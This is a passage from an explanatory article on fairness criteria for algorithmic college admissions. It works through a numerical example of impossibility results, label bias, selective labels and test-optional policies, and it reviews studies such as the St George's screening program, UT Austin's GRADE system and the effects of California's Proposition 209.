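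The proof is short. If a score is calibrated, the scores in each group add up to the number of qualified applicants, which is 580 in A and 420 in B. Let *x* be the average score of unqualified applicants and *y* the average score of qualified ones, and suppose that both are the same in the two groups. Then

420*x* + 580*y* = 580

580*x* + 420*y* = 420

Adding the equations gives *x* + *y* = 1, and substituting this into either one gives *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, so every unqualified applicant must score 0 and every qualified applicant 1. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and would have other solutions. Giving everyone the same score would then always meet the conditions, but a more informative score might not.

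Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Suppose the college would accept a gap of five percentage points between the groups in each average. With base rates of 58% and 42%, a calibrated score could stay within that limit only if qualified applicants averaged at least 0.87 in A and 0.82 in B, far above the actual figures. With base rates of 51% and 49%, the college could give all applicants their group's base rate as a score, and the gaps would be two percentage points.

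Despite both results, a college can use a calibrated score and satisfy equalised odds, as the college did earlier with separate cut-offs and a lottery. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar showed that a calibrated score can occasionally give equal error rates even at a common cut-off. In both cases, the groups' precision stays unequal.

### Conflicts that psychologists found in the 1970s

Much of this was known 45 years earlier. Hutchinson and Mitchell describe how the psychologist Richard Darlington compared selection rules in 1971 by asking how strongly each would allow test scores to correlate with group membership. Write *r* for a correlation, which is 0 if two things are unrelated and 1 if they move together exactly. The rules become

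Cleary: *r*(group, test) = *r*(group, outcome) / *r*(test, outcome)

Thorndike: *r*(group, test) = *r*(group, outcome)

Darlington's third rule: *r*(group, test) = *r*(group, outcome) × *r*(test, outcome)

The third rule resembles equalised odds because it requires group to have no further link with the test score once the outcome is known. Suppose the correlation between group and outcome is 0.2 and the correlation between test and outcome is 0.5. Cleary's rule then requires a correlation of 0.4 between group and test, Thorndike's requires 0.2, the third rule requires 0.1, and demographic parity requires zero. If the test were less accurate, Cleary's rule would allow a larger difference in scores between groups, while the third rule would require a smaller one. Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's rules agree only if the test is perfect or the outcome is unrelated to group, the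 same two exceptions that Kleinberg and colleagues found.

In 1976 Petersen and Novick found a related conflict within single rules. Camilli explains in *Test fairness* (2006) that several rules give different cut-offs depending on whether a college applies them to success or to the risk of failure. Cole's rule, for example, gives qualified applicants the same chance of admission in every group, but someone might equally want unqualified applicants to have the same chance of rejection in every group. The table applies both versions of three rules to the 800 places. Robert Linn described the equal precision rule in 1973 but did not recommend it.

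| Rule | Places when applied to success, A / B | Places when applied to failure, A / B |
|---|---|---|
| Thorndike: places in proportion to qualified applicants, or rejections to unqualified ones | 464 / 336 | 496 / 304 |
| Cole: equal chances for qualified applicants, or for unqualified ones | 434 / 366 | 441 / 359 |
| Equal precision: equally qualified entrants, or equally qualified rejects | 563 / 237 | 574 / 226 |

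Under Thorndike's rule, the allocation of 32 places depends on whether the rule is stated in terms of success or failure. A common cut-off selects the same applicants either way, because requiring at least a 70% chance of success is the same as accepting at most a 30% risk of failure.

Petersen and Novick concluded that group parity rules could justify the discrimination their supporters wanted to correct. They proposed that a college assign a value to each of the four possible results, giving extra weight to those that reduce disadvantage, and then choose the cut-offs with the highest expected total. Camilli considers this desirable but hard to carry out, because people may not agree on the values. Assigning values would at least make the disagreement visible, whereas a college that adopts Thorndike's rule may not notice that it has chosen between two versions of the rule.

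### Which pairs a college can combine

A college can satisfy most pairs of criteria at once, often by deliberately choosing worse applicants from one group than it could have. The table gives the largest number of qualified entrants that the college in the example could expect while satisfying each pair.

| Pair of criteria | Places, A / B | Qualified entrants | What the college has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
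| Equal opportunity and equal precision | 464 / 336 | 590 | Choose worse applicants in A |
| Demographic parity and equal opportunity | 400 / 400 | 586 | Choose worse applicants in B |
| Demographic parity and equal precision | 400 / 400 | 560 | Choose worse applicants in A |
| Demographic parity and equalised odds | 400 / 400 | 400 | Hold a lottery |
| Equalised odds and equal precision | None | None | Impossible |

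The lottery follows from the formula for the admission rate. When both groups have the same error rates, the gap between their admission rates is

(0.58 − 0.42) × (TPR − FPR)

This is zero only if qualified and unqualified applicants have the same chance of a place. A college that wants to meet several criteria at once therefore gives up much more than one that chooses a single criterion and accepts gaps in the others.

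### What each criterion costs in the example

The next table compares the four main rules and equal precision on the same 800 places. Each gap is A's rate minus B's, in percentage points.

| Rule | Admission gap | True positive gap | False positive gap | Precision gap | Qualified entrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cut-off | 20.0 | 15.9 | 9.4 | 5.3 | 640 |
| Equal opportunity | 6.7 | 0 | −1.1 | 12.0 | 627 |
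| Equalised odds | 7.2 | 0 | 0 | 11.1 | 624 |
| Demographic parity | 0 | −8.0 | −6.4 | 15.0 | 620 |
| Equal precision | 32.6 | 31.8 | 20.1 | 0 | 627 |

Requiring equal precision causes as much loss as requiring equal opportunity, but it moves places in the opposite direction, from group B to group A. Qualified applicants would have a 44% chance of a place in B and a 76% chance in A.

The differences in the last column are small. Of the four main rules, demographic parity reduces the number of qualified entrants the most, by about 3%. The choice of rule matters far more to group B, which gets 300 places under the common cut-off and 400 under parity. These effects depend on the numbers in the example, so the next table changes one thing at a time.

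| Change to the example | Qualified entrants under a common cut-off | Loss under equal opportunity | Loss under demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 640 | 13 | 20 |
| Base rates of 66% and 34% | 640 | 27 | 40 |
| Perfect prediction | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| Score reveals only the group's base rate | 464 | 64 | 64 |
| 400 places | 360 | 16 | 20 |
| 1,600 places | 960 | 14 | 20 |

Doubling the gap in base rates doubles the losses. (The second row moves 100 of A's applicants from the bottom band to the top one and 100 of B's the other way.)

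The score's accuracy has an even larger effect on how many qualified applicants are admitted under each criterion. If the score doesn't distinguish between individuals within a group, a common cut-off gives every place to A, whose applicants each have a 58% chance of being qualified. Any move towards equality then replaces some of them with applicants who have a 42% chance. With perfect prediction, equal opportunity never reduces the number of qualified applicants admitted, and parity reduces it only when a group has too few qualified applicants to fill its share.

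Scarcity mainly affects the proportion of qualified entrants lost. Parity reduces their number by 20 whether the college has 400 places or 1,600, which is 5.6% of qualified entrants with 400 places and 2.1% with 1,600. The loss also depends on how much applicants' chances differ near the cut-off. With 1,000 places, neither criterion reduces the number of qualified entrants, because every place that moves goes from one applicant in the 50% band to another. Real scores are more finely graded than five bands, so the first places to move pass between people with almost identical chances. If applicants are spread evenly around the cut-off, moving twice as many places loses about four times as many qualified entrants.

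### Measurements on real applications

In *Learning Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague (2026) trained classifiers on applications to study computer science at the University of California, Irvine. One dataset had 4,442 applications from 2021, and the other had 26,243 from 2018 to 2024. The label came from the final score the university's readers gave each application. They enforced demographic parity, not equal error rates, between low-income and other applicants, and between applicants whose parents had not been to college and the rest.

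The method trains two programs against each other. One predicts the readers' score, and the other uses that prediction to infer the applicant's background. The first program is penalized when the second is correct, and the penalty grows whenever the ratio of the groups' admission rates is too far below a target. On the larger dataset, the best version matched the readers' label for 82.5% of applicants, with ratios above 99% for both kinds of disadvantage. Three other methods matched the label for between 75% and 79% of applicants, mostly with ratios above 90%.

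These figures don't show what a college would give up by enforcing parity, because the main results don't include a classifier trained without a fairness constraint. They are also inconsistent, since a ratio of 99.25% allows a difference in admission rates of at most 0.75 percentage points, but the study reports a difference of 3.2. The study is best read as evidence that a classifier that enforces parity in one way can predict readers' scores better than classifiers that enforce it in some other ways.

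Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague cite Han Zhao and Geoffrey Gordon's proof that, under exact parity, the average of the two groups' error rates is at least half the gap in base rates. In the running example, this minimum is 8%, the same error rate that parity imposed on the perfect classifier. The limit is not very informative for an ordinary classifier, because the common cut-off already gets 26% of decisions wrong and parity raises the average only to 28%.

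In studies with a proper comparison, the loss varies widely. Moving places directly between racial groups would have lowered UCLA's index of applicant quality by only about 1%, whereas parity cost the lender in Hardt and colleagues' credit study 30% of its profit.

### Quotas at a university in Rio de Janeiro

All these calculations assume that an applicant's chance of success doesn't depend on who else is admitted. Machado, Reyes and Riehl (2023), in *The direct and spillover effects of large-scale affirmative action*, studied how a large change in admissions affected students at Rio de Janeiro State University. From 2004, the university reserved 45% of the places in each programme for low-income applicants who were Black, came from public schools or belonged to certain other groups. Within each category, it selected applicants by entrance exam. The last students admitted under the main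 quotas scored about 1.5 standard deviations below the last ones admitted to open places, a much larger gap than the one between neighbouring bands in the running example.

The study first compared quota applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed, in 24 programmes where the quotas usually filled. Applicants on either side of a cut-off are nearly alike, so later differences between them should come from attending the university. Six to nine years after applying, those who attended earned 14% more per hour. They were no more likely to have a degree, since 71% of the narrowly rejected applicants eventually got one elsewhere. But they were 14 percentage points more likely to work at a firm that employed other graduates of their programme, and these firms paid better. After 10 to 13 years, the wage advantage had shrunk to about 2%, though the later estimates are less precise.

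Quotas filled in popular programmes such as law and medicine, but often not in mathematics or teacher training, so some programmes had many more quota students than others. For the second comparison, Machado and colleagues looked at students whose exam scores would have won them a place with or without quotas, and compared how their wages changed after 2004 in programmes with many quota students and in programmes with few. Where the share of quota students rose by 19 percentage points more, these high-scoring students' hourly wages fell by 14% relative to those of similar students in the other programmes, and the loss lasted. High-scoring Black and Indigenous students seem to have lost wages too, although the sample included only about 1,600 of them.

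Machado and colleagues attribute about two thirds of the loss to three causes they could measure. Top students became less likely to find jobs at the better-paying firms linked to the university. White students from private schools, who weren't eligible for the quotas, scored 2.2 percentage points lower on a national exam near graduation. A small part of the loss may come from changes in which top students enrolled.

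The evidence is stronger for quota students near the cut-off than for top students. The comparison for top students assumes that wages for law and medicine graduates would otherwise have followed the same trend as wages for graduates of less popular programmes. Machado and colleagues compared programmes within the same broad field and found similar wage trends in the industries that hired their graduates, but a third of the loss remains unexplained. If the effect is real, a large quota does more harm than the number of qualified entrants suggests. Moving 66 places out of 800 might not have a similar effect.

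### The dispute over California's ban

In California, by contrast, universities stopped using group cut-offs. Before Proposition 209 took effect in 1998, Berkeley ranked applicants on an index of grades and test scores that went up to 8,000. It might guarantee a place to anyone who scored above 7,150, and to Black, Hispanic and American Indian applicants who scored above 6,500.

According to the "mismatch" hypothesis, such preferences can harm the people they help to admit, who might do better among students with similar preparation. The best-known evidence concerns science degrees. In *University Differences in the Graduation of Minorities in STEM Fields*, Arcidiacono, Aucejo and Hotz (2016) used University of California records from before the ban. At every campus, students with weaker preparation were more likely to leave the sciences and took longer to graduate. The researchers modeled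 how students choose a major, with the benefit of studying science depending on both the campus and the student's preparation, and used the model to predict how students would have done elsewhere. In an earlier version of the paper, they concluded that the vast majority of minority students would have been more likely to finish a science degree at a lower-ranked campus. In the published abstract, they make this claim only for less-prepared minority students at top-ranked campuses.

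In *Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility After California's Proposition 209*, Bleemer (2021) tested the mismatch hypothesis by examining what happened when the preferences ended. He linked all Californians who applied to the university as freshmen between 1994 and 2002 to national degree records and California wage records. He then compared changes among Black and Hispanic applicants with changes among white and Asian applicants who had similar grades and scores. If mismatch had been the main effect of the preferences, the Black and Hispanic applicants should have done better after the ban.

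Instead, they did worse on average:

- In the bottom quarter of minority applicants by grades and scores, the share who earned a bachelor's degree anywhere fell by 4.3 percentage points.
- Among all minority applicants, the share who earned a science or engineering degree fell by 1.0 points, and the share who earned a graduate degree by 1.3.
- Their annual wages between the ages of 24 and 34 fell by 5%. Hispanic applicants accounted for this, and Bleemer found no fall for Black applicants.

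The ban also discouraged about 250 Black and 900 Hispanic students a year from applying, most of whom would have got into at least one campus. The results hardly changed when Bleemer adjusted for this drop in applications, which could have distorted the comparison.

Bleemer estimated what white and Asian applicants had lost under the old policy by comparing those just above and just below Berkeley's cut-off. The two groups ended up with similar degrees and wages, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a benefit from admission. Bleemer concludes that the preferences helped minority applicants more than they harmed the people they displaced. Machado and colleagues reply that this conclusion requires an untested assumption that the preferences didn't affect white and Asian students who would have got in anyway. Their results in Rio give reason to doubt this assumption.

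Richard Sander, a UCLA law professor and critic of affirmative action, called Bleemer's results "demonstrably wrong" and objected that the university would not release the data, according to The College Fix's *UC study claims affirmative action ban hurt minorities*. Machado and colleagues note that the ban reduced minority applicants' enrolment at selective campuses by only eight percentage points. If the applicants who no longer enrolled there account for the whole 5% fall in average wages, attending a selective campus would have to raise their wages by more than 80%, which is hard to believe. Part of the fall may have come from applicants who moved between other colleges or from changes unrelated to admissions.

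Bleemer objects that models like the one in the science study predict what students would have done elsewhere without testing the prediction against an actual change in policy. This is a strong objection to the broad claim that preferences harmed most minority students in science. Bleemer found no change after the ban in how well minority students did in introductory science courses or how often they continued. But an average fall of one percentage point in science degrees doesn't rule out gains for a smaller group, such as weakly prepared students who would otherwise have gone to Berkeley. The Rio study is consistent with this narrower claim, since quota students in science and engineering graduated at much lower rates than those in other fields and had no wage gain.

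### How employers read a degree

Graduates also have to persuade employers, who may know that the college used different cut-offs. In the running example, an employer who sees only a graduate's college and group would estimate the chance that the graduate is qualified as 82% for A and 77% for B under the common cut-off, and 85% and 70% under demographic parity. An employer who wants at least a 75% chance would hire from both groups under the common cut-off, but only from A under demographic parity. Federal law forbids American employers to do this by race or sex, but they would still have an incentive to do it.

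Kannan, Roth and Ziani (2018), in *Downstream Effects of Affirmative Action*, asked whether a college could remove the incentive. In their model, each applicant has an ability that nobody observes directly, and the groups' abilities follow different bell curves. An entrance exam measures ability with random error, and so do college grades. The employer knows the admission rule and hires a graduate from group *i* with grade *g* if

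E(ability | grade = *g*, admitted, group = *i*) ≥ *C*

where *C* is the cost of hiring. The college has two aims. It wants employers to have no reason to consider group, and it wants equally able applicants to have the same chance of getting through both college and hiring.

A common cut-off usually fails on both counts. Because the exam is imperfect, a group with lower average ability before admission still has lower average ability after it, so the employer demands higher grades from that group's members. Grades narrow the difference but don't remove it. Suppose that 80% of the qualified entrants in the running example earn good grades, as do 30% of the unqualified ones. Under demographic parity, a graduate with good grades is then 94% likely to be qualified if she comes from A and 86% likely if she comes from B.

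Kannan and colleagues found that a college can give equally able applicants from different groups the same chance of a job and also lead employers to ignore group when hiring. It can do both if it doesn't report grades, as some leading business schools don't, and sets a common admission cut-off high enough that employers want to hire every graduate. If it reports grades, it can choose cut-offs that lead a single employer with a known hiring cost to ignore group. It can't do this for employers with a range of hiring costs if better exam results never reduce an applicant's chance of admission. Under those conditions, it can give equally able applicants the same chance of a job only by admitting nobody.

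Protecting graduates from an employer's suspicion can also reduce how many members of their group get a degree. In the running example, equal precision would give an employer who saw no grades no reason to prefer entrants from either group, but B would have only 237 places. The college would turn away applicants from B with a 70% chance of being qualified while admitting some from A with a 50% chance. A group that cares about how many of its members graduate might accept some suspicion in exchange for more places.

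The model also assumes that college doesn't change anyone's ability, though improving it is most people's main reason for going. And it assumes that the exam is equally fair to both groups. If the exam understated the ability of B's applicants, those who got in would be more able than their scores suggested, and an employer who knew this would have a reason to favour them.

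## Whether the recorded label measures qualification

The running example assumes that its label correctly identifies the 580 qualified applicants in A and the 420 in B. A real college has only a record, such as a degree or an old admission decision, which may be a poor guide to who could do the work. True positive rates, false positive rates, precision, calibration and Thorndike's rule all depend on a count of qualified applicants, so each can change if the college changes its label, even though every decision stays the same.

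Demographic parity doesn't depend on the label, and neither do rules that require the college to treat similar applicants alike or to ignore group membership. Errors in the label still matter under these rules if the college ranks applicants by a score learned from the label.

### Three possible labels

| Label | Who has one | When | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past admission decision | Every past applicant | At once | Selectors' preferences, number of places, who else applied |
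| First-year grades | Students who enrolled | After a year | Choice of courses, strictness of marking, academic support |
| Graduation | Students who enrolled | After several years | Money, family duties, academic support |

Past admission decisions are the easiest labels to collect, but they record only whether the college wanted the applicant. Grades and graduation depend both on what students achieve and on how the college treats them. The choice of label can change how qualified a group appears. For example, the SAT over-predicted Black students' first-year grades but not their chance of returning for a second year.

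Graduation may also be hard to predict for individuals. Dong and colleagues cite research in Wisconsin that found personalised predictions of high school graduation did no better than predictions for whole schools.

### The program at St George's

The best-known case of a computer reproducing selectors' decisions is a program at St George's Hospital Medical School that disadvantaged women and ethnic minorities. In the editorial *A Blot on the Profession*, Lowry and Macpherson (1988) explain that Dr Franglen, a staff member, developed it to reduce the work of choosing whom to interview. The school also hoped to make the choices more consistent. By 1979 the program's scores closely matched the selectors', and by 1982 it did all the initial selection.

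The application form didn't ask about race, so the school inferred it from surname and place of birth. Each year, as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. Two senior lecturers, Aggrey Burke and Joe Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986. In 1988 the commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. Collier (2020) recalls in *a racist episode a necessary reminder* that most of his colleagues ostracised him.

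If an auditor had used the selectors' choices as the label, a classifier that copied the selectors perfectly would have passed nearly every test. Comparing interview rates across racial groups could have revealed a gap, but nobody had recorded the applicants' race.

The makeup of the school's student body did not reveal a problem either. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Lowry and Macpherson point out that such figures are hard to interpret without knowing the group's share of applicants. The commission therefore recommended adding a question about racial origin to the national application form.

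### GRADE at the University of Texas

The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin also used past decisions as its label. *GRADE* (Waters and Miikkulainen, 2013) describes a system trained on 1,467 PhD applications from 2009 to 2012. The system estimated how likely the admissions committee was to admit each of the 588 applicants in 2013, using grades, test scores, the wording of recommendation letters and how often the department had admitted people from the applicant's last university.

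Reviewers only had to read the 148 applications with middling scores in full. For the 27 highest-scoring and 413 lowest-scoring applications, they could just check the score and look for things the system couldn't assess, such as publications. This cut reviewing time by an estimated 74%.

GRADE predicted 87.1% of the committee's decisions correctly, but a system that rejected everyone would have been right 84.4% of the time. The reviewers had also seen GRADE's scores before they decided, so the scores may have caused some of the agreement. Waters and Miikkulainen expected the training data to grow each year as the committee made new decisions. These new labels would partly record how the committee had responded to GRADE.

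The system assigned no weight to applicants' gender, ethnicity or national origin when given them, but this does not establish that the department's decisions rested on academic merit, as the system's developers concluded. Their training method drops attributes that add little to a prediction once the others are included, and it kept only 58 of 427 features. If the committee had undervalued graduates of historically Black universities, the low rates at which those graduates had been admitted could have carried the bias into the score.

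Inside Higher Ed reported similar objections in December 2020, after a talk by GRADE's developers drew criticism on Twitter. Manish Raghavan, who studies bias in algorithms, was surprised that the university had apparently never compared scores across demographic groups.

Lee and colleagues write that the university abandoned GRADE because of concerns about bias, but the dates cast doubt on this. The department told The Register that it had stopped using the system in early 2020, months before the public criticism. The department first said that GRADE could pick up unfair biases, and later that the system was difficult to maintain.

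### Decisions that depend on who else applied

Past decisions can be misleading labels even if the selectors were fair. Suppose 100 more people apply to the college in the example next year, all in the top band. The college has 800 places, so it has to reject 100 people from the 70% band whom it would have admitted this year. Those people would be labeled "unqualified" instead of "qualified", although nothing about them has changed.

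Dong and colleagues studied which selection rules cause the most trouble of this kind, measuring a rule's *instability* by how many existing decisions can change when one more person applies. For example, a music department might want equal numbers of violinists and cellists and fill its spare places with bassists. If another cellist applies, the department may reject two bassists to admit her and a violinist it had turned down, which changes three existing decisions.

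A rule's *variability* is the number of different people whom a single newcomer might displace. With a single ranking, the newcomer can displace only the person in last place. In the earlier example of a programme that uses both English and mathematics scores, who is displaced depends on the newcomer's better subject. Dong and colleagues prove that a model which ranks applicants by a score can reproduce a selection rule only if both measures are at most one.

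They tested the theory on applicants to 199 New York City high school programmes in 2021 and 2022. They applied the same published admission rules to both years, so that only the pool of applicants changed. They then trained models on the 2021 results and tested them on pools with more and more applicants from 2022.

Accuracy barely fell for programmes with a single ranking but fell further for those that combined several. It fell even for the 2021 applicants in the training data, because the newcomers changed those applicants' results. Programmes often combine rankings to get a mixed intake, so past decisions may be especially hard to predict at a college that seeks diversity. However, the study used fixed rules, so it doesn't show how large the effect is when people read the files.

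### What a college can't know about rejected applicants

A college that uses grades or graduation as its label avoids copying its selectors, but it has these records only for the people it admitted. This is the *selective labels* problem. Suppose that everyone admitted in the example enrols. The college will learn that 230 of its 300 entrants from B were qualified, but not how many of the 700 people it rejected from B were. If *x* of them were qualified, B's true positive rate is

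230 / (230 + *x*)

Without further assumptions, *x* could be anything from 0 to 700.

| Rate | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Admission rate | 50% | 30% |
| Precision | 82% | 76.7% |
| True positive rate | 45.1% to 100% | 24.7% to 100% |
| False positive rate | 15.3% to 100% | 9.1% to 100% |

The college can check demographic parity and equal precision exactly, but it can't even tell which group has the higher true positive rate. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops a way to calculate the range of possible values for accuracy and fairness together, without assumptions about how an institution selected people. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) similarly lets the missing outcomes vary freely to see how wrong a fairness measure could be.

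The college can narrow these ranges by making assumptions. For example, it might assume that its rejected applicants are no more likely to be qualified than the weakest band it admitted, and that at least one in ten rejected applicants is qualified. The true positive rate is then between 53.9% and 89.1% in A and between 31.9% and 76.7% in B. The ranges still overlap, so the college can't be sure that it has treated B's qualified applicants worse.

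*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls it naive to ignore the rejected applicants. Suppose that the college considers admitting only the top band in future and tests this rule on its current students. Of its qualified students, 65.9% of those from A and 39.1% of those from B were in the top band. Among all qualified applicants, including those it rejected, the figures are 46.6% and 21.4%.

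Another remedy is to estimate the missing labels. Lenders call this "reject inference", and *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes several versions. A college can extrapolate from the students it admitted, or give extra weight to those whose files resemble those of rejected applicants. In the example, extrapolation would give the correct figure of 190 qualified applicants among B's 700 rejections if the program's scores were still accurate below the cut-off. But the college has no students from the lower three bands, so it can't check whether the scores are accurate there. If people made the decisions, they may also have rejected applicants for reasons that the files don't record.

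The college could instead admit a few rejected applicants at random and see how they do. If it gave 35 places to randomly chosen rejected applicants from B instead of to people in the 70% band, it would lose about 15 qualified entrants, more than by adopting equal opportunity. With a sample of only 35, the estimate of B's true positive rate could also easily be anywhere from about 44% to 73%.

National degree records can supply some of the missing data, as they did in Bleemer's study of California. They show whether rejected applicants graduated elsewhere, but not whether they would have graduated from the college that rejected them.

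A decision-maker can also include the unobserved outcomes of rejected applicants in its goal. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) simulated a lender that considered what rejected borrowers might have repaid, as well as the results of its actual loans. When the repayment records were biased, this lender treated the groups more equally than one that considered only actual loans, and its profits were no lower overall. It earned less when the records were accurate, but that disadvantage disappeared with even a little bias. The method still relies on estimates of the outcomes nobody has seen.

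### When a fifth of B's qualified applicants have the wrong label

Suppose now that the college somehow has a label for everyone, but the records list a random 20% of B's qualified applicants as unqualified. That is 84 people, of whom 46 got places and 38 did not. The college makes the same decisions as before, but it now calculates these rates for B:

- **True positive rate:** 184 / 336 = 54.8%, as before. The errors remove a fifth of the qualified applicants who got in and a fifth of all qualified applicants, so the ratio stays the same.
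- **False positive rate:** 116 / 664 = 17.5%, up from 12.1%. The "unqualified" applicants now include 84 people who are really qualified, and they were much more likely to get in than the others.
- **Precision:** 184 / 300 = 61.3%, down from 76.7%. The number of entrants stays at 300, but a fifth of the qualified ones no longer count.

The gap in precision between A and B grows from 5 percentage points to 21, which makes the college look far more lenient towards B than it was. The gap in false positive rates shrinks from 9 points to 4. The gap in true positive rates remains correct, so the college could adopt equal opportunity and get the same cut-offs as it would with accurate records. Thorndike's rule would give B 293 places instead of 336.

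These results depend on the errors being random. The next table keeps the number of errors at 84 but changes who they affect.

| Qualified applicants from B with the wrong label | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 12.1% | 76.7% |
| 84 at random | 54.8% | 17.5% | 61.3% |
| 84 whom the college rejected | 68.5% | 10.5% | 76.7% |
| 84 whom the college admitted | 43.5% | 23.2% | 48.7% |

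In the third row, B's true positive rate is only two points below A's 70.7%, so the college appears to come close to equal opportunity. This result could occur if the label came from earlier selectors who overlooked the same kind of applicant as the college does. The last row might describe a college that marks B's students too harshly, since harsh marking affects only the people it admits.

Label errors do more damage when a college retrains its program on them. If the program can tell which group applicants belong to, it will learn that B's members are less likely to be labelled qualified at every level. With 20% of B's qualified applicants mislabelled, their 70% band appears to have a 56% chance of being qualified, which is still above A's 50% band, so the same 800 people get in. With 30% mislabelled, B's 70% band appears to have a 49% chance and falls just below A's 50% band. The college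 then gives 700 places to A and 100 to B, and admits 600 qualified applicants instead of 640.

A program that couldn't tell the groups apart would avoid this. It would have a single 70% band with a recorded success rate of 59.5%, well above the next band's 42.5%, so it would admit the same 800 people as before.

### Biased labels and biased inputs

If the error is in the inputs instead of the label, a program can correct it only by using applicants' group membership. Suppose that the SAT understates the ability of B's applicants by 100 points, but the label is accurate. A program that uses group membership can learn from the label that a score of 1300 in B corresponds to 1400 in A.

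*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) reports simulations of both problems, which Baumann and four colleagues first published in 2023. They generated artificial applicants, introduced one kind of bias at a time and tested several corrections. Because they had created the data, they knew each applicant's true label and could compare it with the decision.

| Situation | No correction | Ignoring group membership | Equal admission rates | Equal true positive rates |
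|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disadvantage has lowered one group's actual skills | Gaps between groups | No effect | Equalises admissions but lowers accuracy | Equalises these rates without lowering accuracy |
| The SAT understates one group's skills | Almost no gaps | Creates gaps and lowers accuracy | Little to correct | Little to correct |
| The label understates one group | Gaps between groups | Removes the bias | Removes the bias | Appears to work but fails |

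Their example for the last row was a bank whose staff gave men more time to repay, so equally reliable women had worse records. A bank that equalised true positive rates on those records would have wrongly believed it was treating men and women fairly.

Equal true positive rates held despite the random errors in the running example but failed in the simulation because its errors were not random. They affected borrowers close to the line between good and bad, and most of the others kept the right label.

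The success of the other two corrections also depends on the design. Ignoring sex worked because the remaining inputs contained no information about it, which is rarely true of a college application. Equal admission rates worked because the groups were equally reliable and the bias lowered every woman's record by the same amount. Baumann and colleagues warn that group cut-offs would be less effective against a more complicated bias.

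*Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues, 2025) compared bias corrections in 16 simulated loan scenarios. When the classifier learned from all the data at once, a demographic parity constraint ranked first for fairness in all 16 scenarios, and an equalised odds constraint ranked first for performance in 14. These rankings are less informative than they seem, because demographic parity was itself part of the fairness score and performance was measured as agreement with the simulated loan approvals, which favoured one group by design in 12 of the scenarios.

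If a college knows how often its label is wrong, it can correct the label directly. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) lets developers describe the suspected bias as a small probabilistic program and account for it in training. In a simulation with a 30% chance of mislabelling, accuracy was highest when the assumed rate was also 30%.

In the running example, 20% of B's qualified applicants are mislabelled, so the 70% band has a recorded rate of 56%. Dividing by 0.8 gives the true rate of 70%. A college that wrongly assumed that 40% were mislabelled would divide by 0.6 and get 93%. A college can't tell from the records alone which mislabelling rate is right.

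### Unequal access to tests

Some qualified people never enter the data because they haven't taken a required test. Garg, Li and Monachou (2026), in *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access*, cite a study that found that for every ten poor students who scored well enough for college, another five would have done so but took neither the SAT nor the ACT. They also cite a study in which 78% of high-income students used a test preparation service, compared with 8% of lower-income students.

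Most American colleges no longer require a test score. According to Lee and colleagues, 55% of the colleges on the Common App, a shared application platform, required one in 2019 and 4% did in 2023. The share of applicants who sent scores fell from 76% to 45%.

Garg and colleagues built a model to work out when a college should drop a test. In the model, both groups have the same distribution of skill, with average μ and variance σ². Each part of an application, such as grades or a test, is a signal *θ*ₖ that equals the applicant's skill plus an error. For a given group, the error has average *b*ₖ (the bias) and variance *v*ₖ (the noise). The college knows these numbers and estimates each applicant's skill as

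(μ/σ² + Σ(*θ*ₖ − *b*ₖ)/*v*ₖ) / (1/σ² + Σ 1/*v*ₖ)

A test that understates everyone in B by the same amount does no harm, because the college subtracts the bias. It can't subtract noise, which keeps its estimates close to the average, as in Cole's example of a test that predicted poorly for a minority. B's most able applicants are therefore at a disadvantage if the college knows less about their schools and teachers, even though the groups are equally able.

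For example, let skill have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and let the groups be equal in size. The sum of 1/*v*ₖ measures how informative a file is. Without the test, it is 4 for A and 1 for B, and the test adds 1 to each sum. The college has places for 10% of all students, and everyone in A can take the test.

| Policy | B's share of places | Average skill of entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Test required, everyone in B can take it | 44% | 1.52 |
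| Test required, two thirds of B can take it | 35% | 1.46 |
| Test required, one third of B can take it | 22% | 1.38 |
| No test | 37% | 1.42 |

If everyone can take the test, dropping it reduces both B's share and the average skill of entrants. If two thirds of B can take it, dropping it raises B's share slightly but lowers average skill. If only one third can, dropping it raises both.

Garg and colleagues prove more generally that dropping the test increases diversity only if the disadvantaged group's access to the test is below a threshold that depends on how informative the rest of the application is. If there are no barriers to access, dropping the test always lowers the average skill of admitted students in each group. Simulations based on University of Texas data included cases where dropping the test improved every measure and others where it worsened them all.

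The rest of the application may also have problems. Garg and colleagues cite evidence that recommendation letters for women are weaker than letters for men, and that application essays are more closely related to family income than SAT scores are. A college that drops the test has to rely more on letters and essays.

In an extension of the model, students decide whether a test is worth its cost. If a top college requires the test and a less popular one doesn't, some students of middling ability skip it because they expect a place at the less popular college, while some weaker students take it. The top college can then enroll less able students than the other college, so its best policy depends on what the other college does.

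The college in the model has two advantages that a real one may lack. It can use group membership in its estimates, which American colleges can no longer do with race, and it knows exactly how much each signal understates each group. A real college would have to estimate this by comparing applicants' test scores with their later results, and the estimate would be wrong if those results were biased in the same way.

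## How admissions tools are audited

An auditor who compares a tool's results across groups has to work with whatever labels and group records exist. Before calculating anything, the auditor also makes several choices, and each of them can change the verdict:

1. **The decision to examine.** A tool may score an essay, set the order in which officers read files or fill the places. If officers read the top 20% of applications first, the auditor could examine who is in that 20% or who finally gets in, and the two can give different results.
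2. **The groups to compare.** The auditor decides which attributes to use and whether to combine them, for example by looking at women in group B separately.
3. **The label.** Every criterion that refers to qualified applicants needs one.
4. **The criterion, and the largest gap to tolerate.** The auditor should settle both before seeing any results. The college in the running example fails equal opportunity and satisfies calibration within groups, so someone who chose afterwards could reach either verdict.
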